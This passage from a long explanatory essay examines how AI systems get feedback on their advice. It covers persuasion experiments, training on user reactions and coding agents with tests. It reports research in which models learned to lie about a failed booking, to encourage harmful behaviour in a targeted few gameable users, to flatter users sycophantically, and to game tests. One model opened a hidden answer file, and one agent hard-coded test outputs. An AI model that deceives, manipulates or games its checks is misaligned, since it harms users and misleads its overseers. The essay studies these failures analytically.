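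Quantity therefore explains a substantial part of the AI's success, and apparently most or all of its lead over the debaters. Adapting to replies may still have helped. The constrained AI moved opinion by about 10 points with some 350 words, and nobody tested whether the same words would have worked as well as a static text. The constraint also slowed the AI's replies and left it less room to answer what people had said, so it may have weakened the AI's use of feedback.

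The coaching tested feedback more directly, because the debaters had not previously known how persuasive they were. It raised their persuasive effect by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. Bandit theory would predict roughly this result, because each debater had only about 20 earlier conversations to learn from and people's opinions shift for many reasons.

### Whether models use what readers reveal

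A system that gets fast feedback from its reader may not use it well. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested this with a game about three policy proposals. The persuader wants the other player to choose one of them, say A. The other player knows only some of the proposals' effects and initially prefers C, but would prefer B after learning all of them. The persuader must therefore reveal some facts and withhold others, depending on what the other player knows and values. In half the games the persuader could see the other player's knowledge and values, and in the other half it had to find out by asking.

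The researchers compared OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, with human persuaders in a game. The other player was first a bot that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, then a person acting out assigned values, and finally a person with their own values. The table gives the percentage of games in which the persuader succeeded.

| Other player | o3, had to ask | o3, could see | Human, had to ask | Human, could see |
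|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6 | 65 | 29 | 22 |
| Person with assigned values | 51 | 66 | 34 | 35 |
| Person with own values | 43 | 94 | 37 | 54 |

Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance when it had to ask for information. It asked almost five questions per game but also revealed more than five facts, while human persuaders asked six questions and revealed two or three. With people, o3 asked less than one question per game and still succeeded about half the time. Moore and colleagues suggest that people often volunteered what they valued, and that some responded to the volume of information or to rhetoric that would have had no effect on the bot. The 94 percent comes from only 18 games, but in all three settings o3 did better when it could see the information than when it had to learn it during the conversation.

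Other research has found related weaknesses. According to *BED-LLM* (2025), keeping earlier questions and answers in a model's context often fails to make its beliefs consistent with them. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' changes of belief moved further from those that probability theory requires as a game went on. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), however, found that models can generally discover unstated preferences by talking to a user, although their success varied a lot between tasks. The weaknesses are faults in particular models, and better ones may not have them, so a safety argument that relied on them would weaken as models improved.

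A system can also get feedback from more than the words a reader types. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot that received physiological signals from the people it was trying to persuade asked a question in 68 percent of its replies, compared with 92 percent without the signals. A system with such sensors may get feedback that the reader never chose to give, which removes some of the filtering.

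### Changed opinions and signed petitions

A system that knew the reader's opinion perfectly might still be poor at predicting what the reader will do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter a name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. They also rated their support for the petition before and after the conversation.

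The conversations made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second, compared with a chat about something unrelated. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

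Neither correlation differs significantly from zero, but both are imprecise because there are so few points. A standard calculation gives 95 percent ranges of about −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.78, so a moderate correlation could still exist. The results for individual strategies are more informative. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue changed opinions more than any other strategy but added the fewest signatures, 16.2 per hundred people. A strategy that let the model combine all the techniques added 23.7. A system that chose its strategy by watching opinions would therefore have picked the worst of the eight for signatures. It would still have gained many signatures, but about a third fewer than it could have.

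Opinions changed mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who had. A sceptic who changes their mind during a chat gives the system a clear sign of success, but a supporter who agrees at both the beginning and the end does not, even if the conversation is the reason they sign.

A system can correct this mistake only if somebody measures what people do. In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had an AI compete with professional fundraisers for donations to Save the Children. They told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, because the earlier petition research had measured actions and found that approach effective. The AI therefore received feedback on behaviour through its instructions. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence,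 compared with 6.6 pence for the fundraisers.

An AI that sees only its conversations also can't tell how long its effects last. The same researchers recontacted participants five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

Readers' reactions are also a poor guide to whether claims are true. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether participants felt that the other side had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). A system that adjusts to how readers respond can therefore become more convincing without becoming more accurate, and a reader who follows its advice may discover the errors only later.

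### When the reader is the target

The argument that missing feedback limits an advisory system is weakest when the system aims to change what the reader believes or decides during the conversation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 2,000 people each chose one of five books, one of which was sponsored. Depending on the condition, 22 to 61 percent chose the sponsored book, compared with the 20 percent expected from random choice. A seller needs nothing further from the buyer after such a choice, and an operator can easily record it.

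Removing the feedback would not protect people much in such cases, because persuasion does not depend heavily on trial and error. In the 2025 experiments, static messages had most of the effect of a dialogue, and o3 persuaded people while asking them almost nothing. The models had already learned most of the skill in training, which can also use people's reactions to earlier messages.

The argument is stronger when influencing the reader is only a step towards another goal. Suppose an AI system advises an engineer on the settings of a chemical plant. Within ten minutes it may find out which explanation the engineer accepts, which makes the engineer more likely to try the new settings. But it learns nothing about whether the settings work or, if it aims to damage the plant, whether they would cause damage. The engineer's agreement could even be misleading, since a confident explanation can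 persuade the engineer to approve settings that ruin the next batch. To improve the settings by trial and error, the system needs measurements from the plant, although quick feedback from the engineer may help it persuade the engineer to send them.

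## Learning from many readers through training

A chatbot without memory loses an engineer's reaction when the conversation ends, but its developer can keep many readers' reactions and train the next version on them. Training therefore closes the feedback loop between versions, although the loop stays open within each conversation.

The developer's software first logs what readers do after each answer, such as clicking a link, giving a thumbs-up or writing again. The developer uses these records to train a reward model, a program that predicts how people would react to a piece of text. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of answers that no person has read. The chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last step is a form of reinforcement learning, which means training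 on scores rather than on examples to copy.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that people put a heart on only about 0.1 percent of the messages from Meta's chatbot. But OpenAI has more than one billion active users, according to CTV News. If a billion people each read ten replies a week and reacted at that rate, the company would collect 10 million reactions a week.

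Feedback through training takes longer to arrive than feedback within a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to its model GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. But each round includes so many trials that a learner loses little by having few rounds, as long as readers don't change much between them.

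### Seven million pairs of advertisements

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that Meta trained to rewrite advertisements. An advertiser enters a text, the model offers variations, and the advertiser chooses which to run. The model has no tools, so it can't publish an advertisement or look up how many people clicked on it.

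The training data came from an older feature that let advertisers test several of their own texts for the same advertisement. The picture, title and target audience stayed the same, so any difference in click rate came from the text or from chance. The researchers kept English texts with at least 2,000 views and formed about 7 million pairs, marking the text with the higher click rate in each as preferred.

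The reward model gives each text y a score r(y), and the scores determine how likely one text is to beat another:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

Two texts with equal scores each have a predicted 50 percent chance of winning, and a text that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded results. On new pairs, the reward model then predicted the winner about 57 percent of the time. That is not much better than a coin toss, but chance decides many of these pairs. Two equally good texts with 2,000 views each and a true click rate of 3 percent will often differ by half a percentage point in their recorded click rates.

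In the next stage, the language model wrote variations and the researchers trained it to maximise

score − β × (drift from the original model) − α × (length)

where β and α set the size of the two penalties. The first keeps the model from changing too much, and the second counteracts a tendency to write longer and longer texts. After too many training steps, the scores still rose but the texts became repetitive or irrelevant, probably because the training had begun to exploit errors in the reward model. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose an earlier version, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human ratings.

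In a ten-week test in early 2024, about half of 34,849 advertisers in the United States got AdLlama, and the rest got a model that had only learned to imitate good examples. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7 percent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent of views. The 95 percent range for this increase, calculated from the published error, is about 1 to 13 percent, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more variations, which suggests that they liked its texts.

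No single shop could have learned this alone. To reliably detect a difference between click rates of 3.1 and 3.3 percent, an owner would need about 120,000 views of each text. If one click in fifty leads to a sale, detecting the same proportional difference in sales takes about 6 million views of each text. Even with Facebook's data, Jiang and colleagues found purchases too sparse to train on, so they used clicks, although they regard purchases as the true goal. As a result, a text that attracts curious people who never buy anything scores as well as one that brings in customers.

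AdLlama did not yet learn from the results of its own advertisements, because people had written all the ones in its training data. Jiang and colleagues call this a single offline round and suggest using the results of AI-written advertisements in later ones. The model would then learn from the effects of its own writing without needing any tools. Meta is unusually well placed to do this because it runs the site where the advertisements appear, so it can record what the public did as well as what the advertiser thought. The developer of a tax chatbot never receives its users' tax bills, and has to rely mostly on their reactions to the advice.

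### Hearts, thumbs and flattery

Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot on users' heart reactions. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. Their reward model predicted how many hearts a new version would get. Across ten earlier versions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual counts.

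The researchers then trained three versions that differed only in the weight the reward gave to predicted hearts, and compared them on at least a million real prompts each. A low weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent and a higher one by 28 percent. The chatbot became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 4 percent with the low weight and 16 percent with the higher one.

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. Of the two versions trained on hearts, the one that gave them more weight sometimes said goodbye in one reply after another. Both versions also asked only about half as many follow-up questions. An adviser that asks fewer questions learns less about the person it is advising, so training on reactions can reduce the feedback available within a conversation.

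OpenAI had a more serious problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning it pleased users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It confirmed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

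OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' positive reactions. Testing whether users like a model can't expose a fault that they enjoy, because it measures the same approval that the training rewarded.

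It is less clear how much of the problem the thumbs data caused, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and added newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company could say only that each might have contributed. The person with the bad back faced the same attribution problem, but OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and could, in principle, have tested the changes one at a time and in combination.

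In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough, because a developer that measured satisfaction by whether people came back could count flattery as a success. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"; Lee, 2026) describes a Stanford experiment with 2,405 people in which those who talked to a flattering AI became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise, but also trusted the AI more and wanted to use it again.

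### Targeting a few readers or flattering everyone

Readers differ in what they reward, and a model may learn to treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users mostly played by a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The chatbot was another copy of the same model, which had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users. The researchers then trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and used the new version in the next round.

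Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller might not find out until they got to the airport, long after giving a good rating.

In another setting, users asked for support with problems such as drug use or violent urges. The researchers made a small share of them "gameable", meaning that they gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2 percent were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving the other users appropriate advice. In most of these tests, the descriptions implied that the gameable users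 were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without such an obvious clue.

This kind of targeting is hard to detect from averages. If 2 percent of users rate a new version 50 points higher and everyone else rates it the same, the average rises by one point, which looks like a modest improvement. The most harmful models in the study often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2 percent of users were gameable, they scored the same as the original.

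Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the training data, did little to prevent the harmful behaviour in the support conversations, although it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

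These experiments show that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often it happens in real products. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and no real people took part. They argue that a small minority of real users probably do reward harmful answers, and that this is enough for training to produce manipulation.

In a follow-up from November 2026, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on conversations with simulated users. Some of these users secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the model couldn't tell which ones. The researchers varied the share of these users from none to half. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half of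 the posters to be at fault.

Before training, the model told about 34 percent of the posters at fault that they were not in the wrong. Training without any validation-seeking users left this figure almost unchanged, but each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users raised it by 3 to 4 points. The rate rose almost as much when posters at fault asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong (11 points on average) as when they made no such request (13 points).

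The model could still distinguish validation-seekers from other posters as well as before, but it now sided more readily with both groups, so the harm spread to people who had asked for the opposite of validation. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model each user's goal during training, it learned to target validation-seekers instead, siding with them at least 96 percent of the time, whether or not they were at fault. It also became stricter with other posters who were at fault.

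The two studies are compatible, because background descriptions revealed which users were gameable in the first, while opening messages revealed little about the user's goal in the second. A model that remembers earlier conversations will usually know more about the user, so memory may make targeting easier. Both studies used small models and simulated people, but their results suggest that hiding users' traits from a model doesn't prevent bad advice and only changes who gets it.

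### What developers do with reactions now

Meta has become more cautious about training directly on reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the company's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta deployed eight new versions in about nine months and compared each with the version then in use for a week. Seven of the eight increased use, and the largest rise in how much active users engaged was 19.4 percent.

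Version 12 was the exception. On conversations from real users, a reward model preferred version 12's answers to the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, a record, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9 percent. The training had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model scored wrongly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) illustrates this pressure with a system that writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N selects more extreme scores, which can result from scoring errors as well as from the quality of the answers. Nie and colleagues now treat a preference rate above 65 percent as a warning.

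Their main reward comes from trained annotators who compare answers. They also built models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but use these only to help choose example answers for training, not as a direct reward. One reason is that people usually save their thumbs-up for the final answer rather than give it to a clarifying question, so the predictor favours long answers over questions. Another is that people often react at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common.

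Readers still influence the outcome, because Meta tests each version on real users and measures their engagement. These tests are also trials, although eight versions give far fewer chances to select than millions of scored answers do. A model trained on conversations with the latest version produced 10.6 percent more engagement among active users than one trained on conversations with older versions. Old feedback is less useful partly because it concerns answers the current model would no longer give.

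Other developers have made the loop much faster. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests edits for a programmer to accept or ignore. The company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. A version trained this way made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Learning through training therefore does not require the delay of months that some developers choose.

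Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, a coding agent that can also run commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In one comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the project 2.28 percent more often. Whether edits stay reflects their real effect more closely than a thumbs-up does, since programmers tend to remove code that doesn't work.

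The reward still had loopholes. Cursor initially discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue more of them on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a penalty. Later, Composer began to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. It ended up asking too many questions, whereas training on hearts had made Meta's chatbot ask too few. The developers found both loopholes and changed the reward.

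Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get something done. This is plausible for programmers, who notice when code is missing or broken, but much less so for someone who asks whether to apologise to a friend and is pleased to be told not to.

### Public text as a slower route

Information about a system's effects can also reach later versions without any log of reactions. Someone might write on a gardening forum that a chatbot told them to prune a plum tree in January and that the tree then caught silver leaf disease. That post may be included if a later model is trained on text from the web. News stories, court records and research papers can carry the same kind of information. OpenAI's public account of the GPT-4o update describes how an AI system affected its users, and later models may learn from it.

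This route is weaker in most respects. The post may appear a year after the advice, and the next model may come out months after that. Very few people write about advice they followed, and those who do probably write mostly about disasters and triumphs. Posts seldom include the exact question and answer, so a model can't easily connect the result with particular wording. OpenAI listed "fresher data" among the changes in its April 2025 update, but did not say whether the data included anything about ChatGPT's earlier advice.

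A forum post used in training has one advantage over a thumbs-up because it can describe what happened outside the conversation. The gardener may have liked the advice at the time and learned months later that it was wrong. A reward model trained on reactions would count the advice as good, while the forum post gives the season, the treatment and the disease. Unlike reinforcement learning, ordinary training on such text teaches the model to predict what people write, without rewarding it for any effect. The model could use the information to give better pruning advice or, if it had harmful aims, to avoid a method that had failed.

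### Who is doing the trial and error

In the shop example, the system that edited the site chose each trial based on the last one. Training on reactions works more like plant breeding. A breeder gets larger flowers by keeping seed from the plants with the largest ones, without designing the petals and without any plant running an experiment. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the new behaviour came only from random variation in the chatbot's answers. The chatbot did not need to plan an experiment, remember one or know that it was being trained, and the researchers had not written the lie about the booking.

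The developer runs the training, but training can produce a strategy that neither the developer nor any single version of the system thought of. An advice-only system may get too little feedback to refine a manipulative message over fifty attempts, while its successor starts with a message that training has refined over millions, and a ban on tools does not prevent this.

This difference affects which strategies the process can find. A system that chooses its own trials can follow up a surprising result with a test designed to explain it, and carry out a plan over many steps. Training on reactions favours whatever raises the score of an answer or a short conversation. Nie and colleagues optimised only the final reply in each conversation. Williams and colleagues used conversations of one or two turns for their main results. When they tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful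 behaviour did not increase significantly. They expect better methods to remove this limit. For now, the process is much better suited to finding a flattering sentence than a plan that takes a year to produce results.

Learning through training also gives the developer more control than letting a system experiment on its own during deployment. The developer can inspect the signals, change the reward, test a version before releasing it and withdraw it afterwards, or keep reactions out of training entirely. These options help only if the developer measures the right thing and acts on it. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed something odd before the release, but the company gave more weight to users' approval. The time between releases matters too. A company that releases a version every ten weeks has time to hear from people who regret following its advice, but one that releases a version every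 five hours will have trained several more before most of those people realize the advice was bad.

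## How tools, and people who report back, restore the loop

Training carries lessons from one version of a model to the next, but a system with tools can get results much sooner, sometimes before it has finished its answer. Premise 4 assumes that nobody provides such tools. This is already false for coding agents, which run tests, read the errors and try again. Whether the premise holds is harder to judge for systems that still look like advisers because they take a question and return text.

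### Oracles that act before they answer

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, August 2026) starts from the definition of a "stationary stochastic oracle", a system with a fixed set of possible answers to each question, with fixed odds. A language model with no tools and no memory is one. If someone asks it the same question in March and again in May, the possible answers and their odds are the same. Events in between can affect the answer only if the person includes them in the question, so all feedback has to pass through the person.

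An agentic oracle has at least one of two further abilities. It can pursue a goal through its own steps, such as splitting up the question, checking partial results and changing its plan. Or it can use an environment, such as files, a database or the web, with either read-only access or read-write access, which also lets it change things. The probability of each answer then depends on the question, what the oracle has retained from earlier calls, and the current state of the environment. Whoever asked the question receives only the final answer.

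The effects of earlier advice can persist in both the retained information and the environment. Suppose an agentic oracle can read a shop's website, and the owner rewrites the payment page because the oracle suggested it. The oracle may now answer the same question differently, even though the owner has reported nothing. This is a closed loop even if the oracle can't change the site itself.

Wang treats the oracle as a black box to its user. A short question may set off a long series of searches, repairs and checks, and the bill may show only a total. Someone who asks for advice on a database and gets a paragraph back may not know whether the system only thought about the database, inspected it, or changed it and then inspected the result. The user therefore can't judge from the output alone whether premise 4 holds.

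### What each kind of access adds

| Access | What the system can observe | How soon | Who still filters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live search | Public traces of what happened, such as reviews and news | Minutes to years after the event | Whoever decides to publish |
| Lasting memory | Nothing new, but earlier advice and reports remain available | At once | The reader who made the reports |
| Running code in an isolated environment | Output, errors and test results | Usually seconds or minutes | Nobody, though someone chose the tests |
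| Acting on live systems | Sales, logs and sensor readings | As soon as the effect occurs | Nobody, though someone chose what to record |
| Automated laboratory | Measurements of physical reactions | About a day for a reaction, weeks for a large round | Whoever decides which data the software returns |

Live search restores part of the loop, even though it is read-only. Suppose an AI adviser told the shop owner in March to put the delivery price on the first page. In May, it can open the shop's public site, see whether the price is there, and read what customers have written since. The owner is no longer its only source of feedback, but customers who write reviews are a biased sample, and the sales figures remain private.

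The system also has to interpret what it finds on a web page. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the observations that an environment returns, such as web pages or the output of a program, from rewards, such as a score for a correct answer. A page of reviews contains no score for the advice given in March. To use the page as feedback, the system has to know what it advised and work out whether the reviews have anything to do with that advice.

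Memory supplies the first of these. Without it, the owner would have to send the whole record again with every question. Wang proves that an oracle that keeps such a record can do some tasks more efficiently than an otherwise equally capable one that needs the record sent each time.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, studied how models behave when they can see their earlier attempts. They added a mock file system to the word game Wordle and hid the solution in one of the files, so that software could detect when a model cheated by opening it. Each of three models played 20 series of ten games, with all earlier games in the series kept in its context. The models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they found the file and cheated. Once a model had cheated, it almost always did so again.

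The experiment had no comparison group of models that forgot each game, so it doesn't show how much memory contributed. Differences between the series unrelated to learning may have caused some of the repetition. Still, a model without memory would have had to find the file again in every game.

Running code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, gives fast results that no person has filtered. But those results are about the program, not the people who will use it. An adviser can check in a sandbox that a new checkout button works on a small screen, but not whether it sells more garden chairs. Even for programs, the gain can be small. Coding agents that Lin and colleagues barred from running code fixed almost as many bugs as agents allowed to run it.

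An owner can let an AI system read live data without letting it change anything. A system that can only read the shop's sales records is still advice-only, because the owner has to make every change. But it can follow sales hour by hour after each change, without relying on the owner's memory or willingness to report. It can still test changes only as fast as the owner makes them. Permission to edit the site removes that limit too, but the system then acts directly and is no longer just an adviser.

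Editing a live system also risks what Wang calls goal loss. A wrong answer in text usually leads only to another question, but a wrong action can make the goal unreachable, for example by deleting the only copy of a file. As with failures that someone detects and stops, unlimited retries don't remove this risk, and it adds up over a long plan. If each attempt at a step has a 30 percent chance of success and a 1 percent chance of ruining everything, the chance of completing 20 steps is (0.30 / 0.31)²⁰, or 52 percent. Wang shows that such a risk can limit the quality a system can reach, however many attempts it makes. The risk is close to zero in a sandbox that someone can reset, so a system can fail there any number of times.

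### When the feedback measures the wrong thing

A system with tools can make several attempts before it answers. In one of Wang's models, an agentic oracle passes a question to several internal models in turn until a checker accepts a result. If each attempt independently has a 50 percent chance of producing a usable result, three attempts give an 87.5 percent chance of success, as long as the checker accepts every usable result and no others. Most real checkers are proxy signals, which are easy to compute but only roughly related to what the reader wants.

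Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy without achieving the real aim. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats it as a warning sign when the proxy score rises from one step to the next while an independent measure of the task falls. It adds that some exploits are present from the start, and that others raise the score without changing the quality of the work.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out that a model can also exploit a score without any training, by adapting to the results in its context. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 2024 papers by Pan and colleagues and by McKee-Reid and colleagues.

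Chen and colleagues tested what happens when some of the feedback is wrong. They took 184 programming problems and, in each, swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so that a correct program would fail both. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote a program for each problem and revised it up to eight times. After each attempt, the model received one test that its program had failed, which could be either a correct test or a swapped one. A separate set of hidden tests, all correct, measured how good the programs were.

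All six models got worse over the turns, and most dropped the most in their first revision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept declining to the end, although it improved steadily when the researchers left the tests intact. Most models rarely wrote the false answer directly into the program. More often, they decided they had misread the problem and changed a correct program to fit the new reading. "Hacking" is a harsh word for that, since a person who trusted the tests might do the same.

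For these models, false reports did more harm than no reports. A reader who says that a working suggestion failed, perhaps because they misapplied it, could mislead an adviser in the same way.

Training can make a model more or less likely to follow false feedback. Chen and colleagues counted 229 cases of hacking by a small Qwen model, and 855 after training it to revise programs in response to test results. When they included false tests in the training, the count fell to 85. That version's success rate rose by 2.8 percentage points over eight revisions, while the version without such training fell from 47.0 to 41.4 percent. But including false tests also made the model slightly worse on a separate set of problems where the feedback was correct.

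Tests can also mislead when they are all correct but cover too little. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating system. The agents could run visible tests of each separate feature as often as they liked, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. For example, a visible test for a database might sort some records, while a hidden one might combine two tables, then group and filter the result.

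The agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores tended to grow with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, the value that only one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the code. More trials did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings it widened as the search went on.

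In the most extreme case, an agent had to build a C compiler. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure ranked the table higher because it had the better visible score.

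Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Usually the features worked separately but failed in combination. An honest programmer with limited skill might produce the same result, so the gap measures lack of skill as well as cheating. When the researchers let the agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on one database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

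Human supervision doesn't necessarily fill such gaps either. Zhao and colleagues also examined a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built with continuous human guidance and a well-known collection of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Most of its failures came from accepting faulty programs that a compiler should reject. The collection contained only valid programs, so the feedback had never exposed this fault.

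An earlier study by the same team, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, tracked the gap over a longer series of trials. Agents had up to 100 steps to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics processors. They could see how fast each piece ran by itself, while a hidden test measured whether a whole AI model trained faster with the new code. The share of tasks that improved on the visible measure was higher than the share that improved on the hidden one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

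Some of this is probably innocent, since a faster part may make little difference to a large program. But someone who wanted faster training would have gained little from many of the extra steps. The team also had the agents review their own work for signs of hacking. One version lowered the hacking rate on the graphics tasks from 78.5 to 59.1 percent, but raised it from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on ten scheduling and packing problems. Roth and colleagues found that telling models not to cheat reduced cheating in every model they tested but didn't eliminate it.

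Tools restore the feedback loop only for what they measure. An adviser that can run tests learns to write programs that pass them, but side effects the tests don't cover can grow unnoticed from one trial to the next.

### One laboratory run by people, another by robots

OpenAI has connected GPT-5 to biological experiments twice, first through people and then through robots.

| | December 2025 | February 2026 |
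|---|---|---|
| Task | Joining pieces of DNA | Making protein without living cells |
| Who ran the experiments | Scientists | Robots, with people preparing the materials |
| Rounds | 5 | 6 |
| Reactions tested | 44 | Over 36,000 |
| Measurements of each reaction | 1 | Usually 4 |
| Time per round | 1–2 days | About a month on average |
| Best result | 2.6 times as efficient | 40 percent cheaper |

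OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes the earlier project, a collaboration with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. The aim was to improve molecular cloning, in which scientists join a piece of DNA to a carrier and get bacteria to take it up and copy it. For the joining step, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten reactions per round. Scientists carried them out, counted the resulting bacterial colonies, and uploaded the data. GPT-5 received the data on the best reactions and proposed the next batch. The prompts followed a fixed form, and the scientists offered no ideas of their own.

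For the other step, getting the DNA into the bacteria, GPT-5 proposed 13 changes in a single round. The best one was to spin the cells down, remove half the liquid and mix them again before adding the DNA. This made the step 36 times as efficient, whereas five rounds on the joining step brought a 2.6-fold gain.

The two figures come from different steps with different room for improvement, so they don't show that iteration added little. Biologists have used the standard joining method since 2009, and the best-known improvement to it that OpenAI found was about 2.5-fold, so 2.6-fold may have been close to the most anyone could expect. The other step had an easy gain left, because people generally avoid handling these fragile cells in that way. The fixed prompts also kept GPT-5 looking for new ideas when it might have done better to refine a good one. A clean test would take one step and try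 the same number of reactions twice, once in a single batch and once over five rounds, and repeat the comparison several times.

Another problem is that each reaction was measured only once. Suppose none of the 44 reactions was better than the standard one, and the random error had a standard deviation half as large as the standard result. The best of the 44 would still typically appear about twice as good as the standard. When the scientists retested the eight leading reactions, many did less well than at first. OpenAI noted that one lucky result could cause a whole family of reactions to be kept for later rounds, so GPT-5 probably spent some of its five rounds following up chance results.

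The reaction that held up best came from the fifth and last round. GPT-5 may have learned from the first four rounds, but a reaction picked at random would also have come from the fifth about one time in five.

Prior knowledge seems to have mattered at least as much as the results. The winning reaction used two extra proteins, one that untangles loose ends of DNA and one that helps each end find its match. Adding either protein alone made the reaction work less well than the standard version. A learner that tried one addition at a time and kept only what helped would have rejected both. GPT-5 proposed them together, presumably because it had learned from published research how they interact. In Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work*, Miles Wang of OpenAI called the improvement new but "not a foundational breakthrough in molecular biology".

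The project also tested a laboratory robot. The robot's plates had only about a tenth as many colonies as plates prepared by hand, but it measured a 2.13-fold gain for one modified reaction, compared with 2.39-fold by hand. The loss affected the standard and modified reactions about equally, so it had little effect on the comparison between them.

### What the robots added

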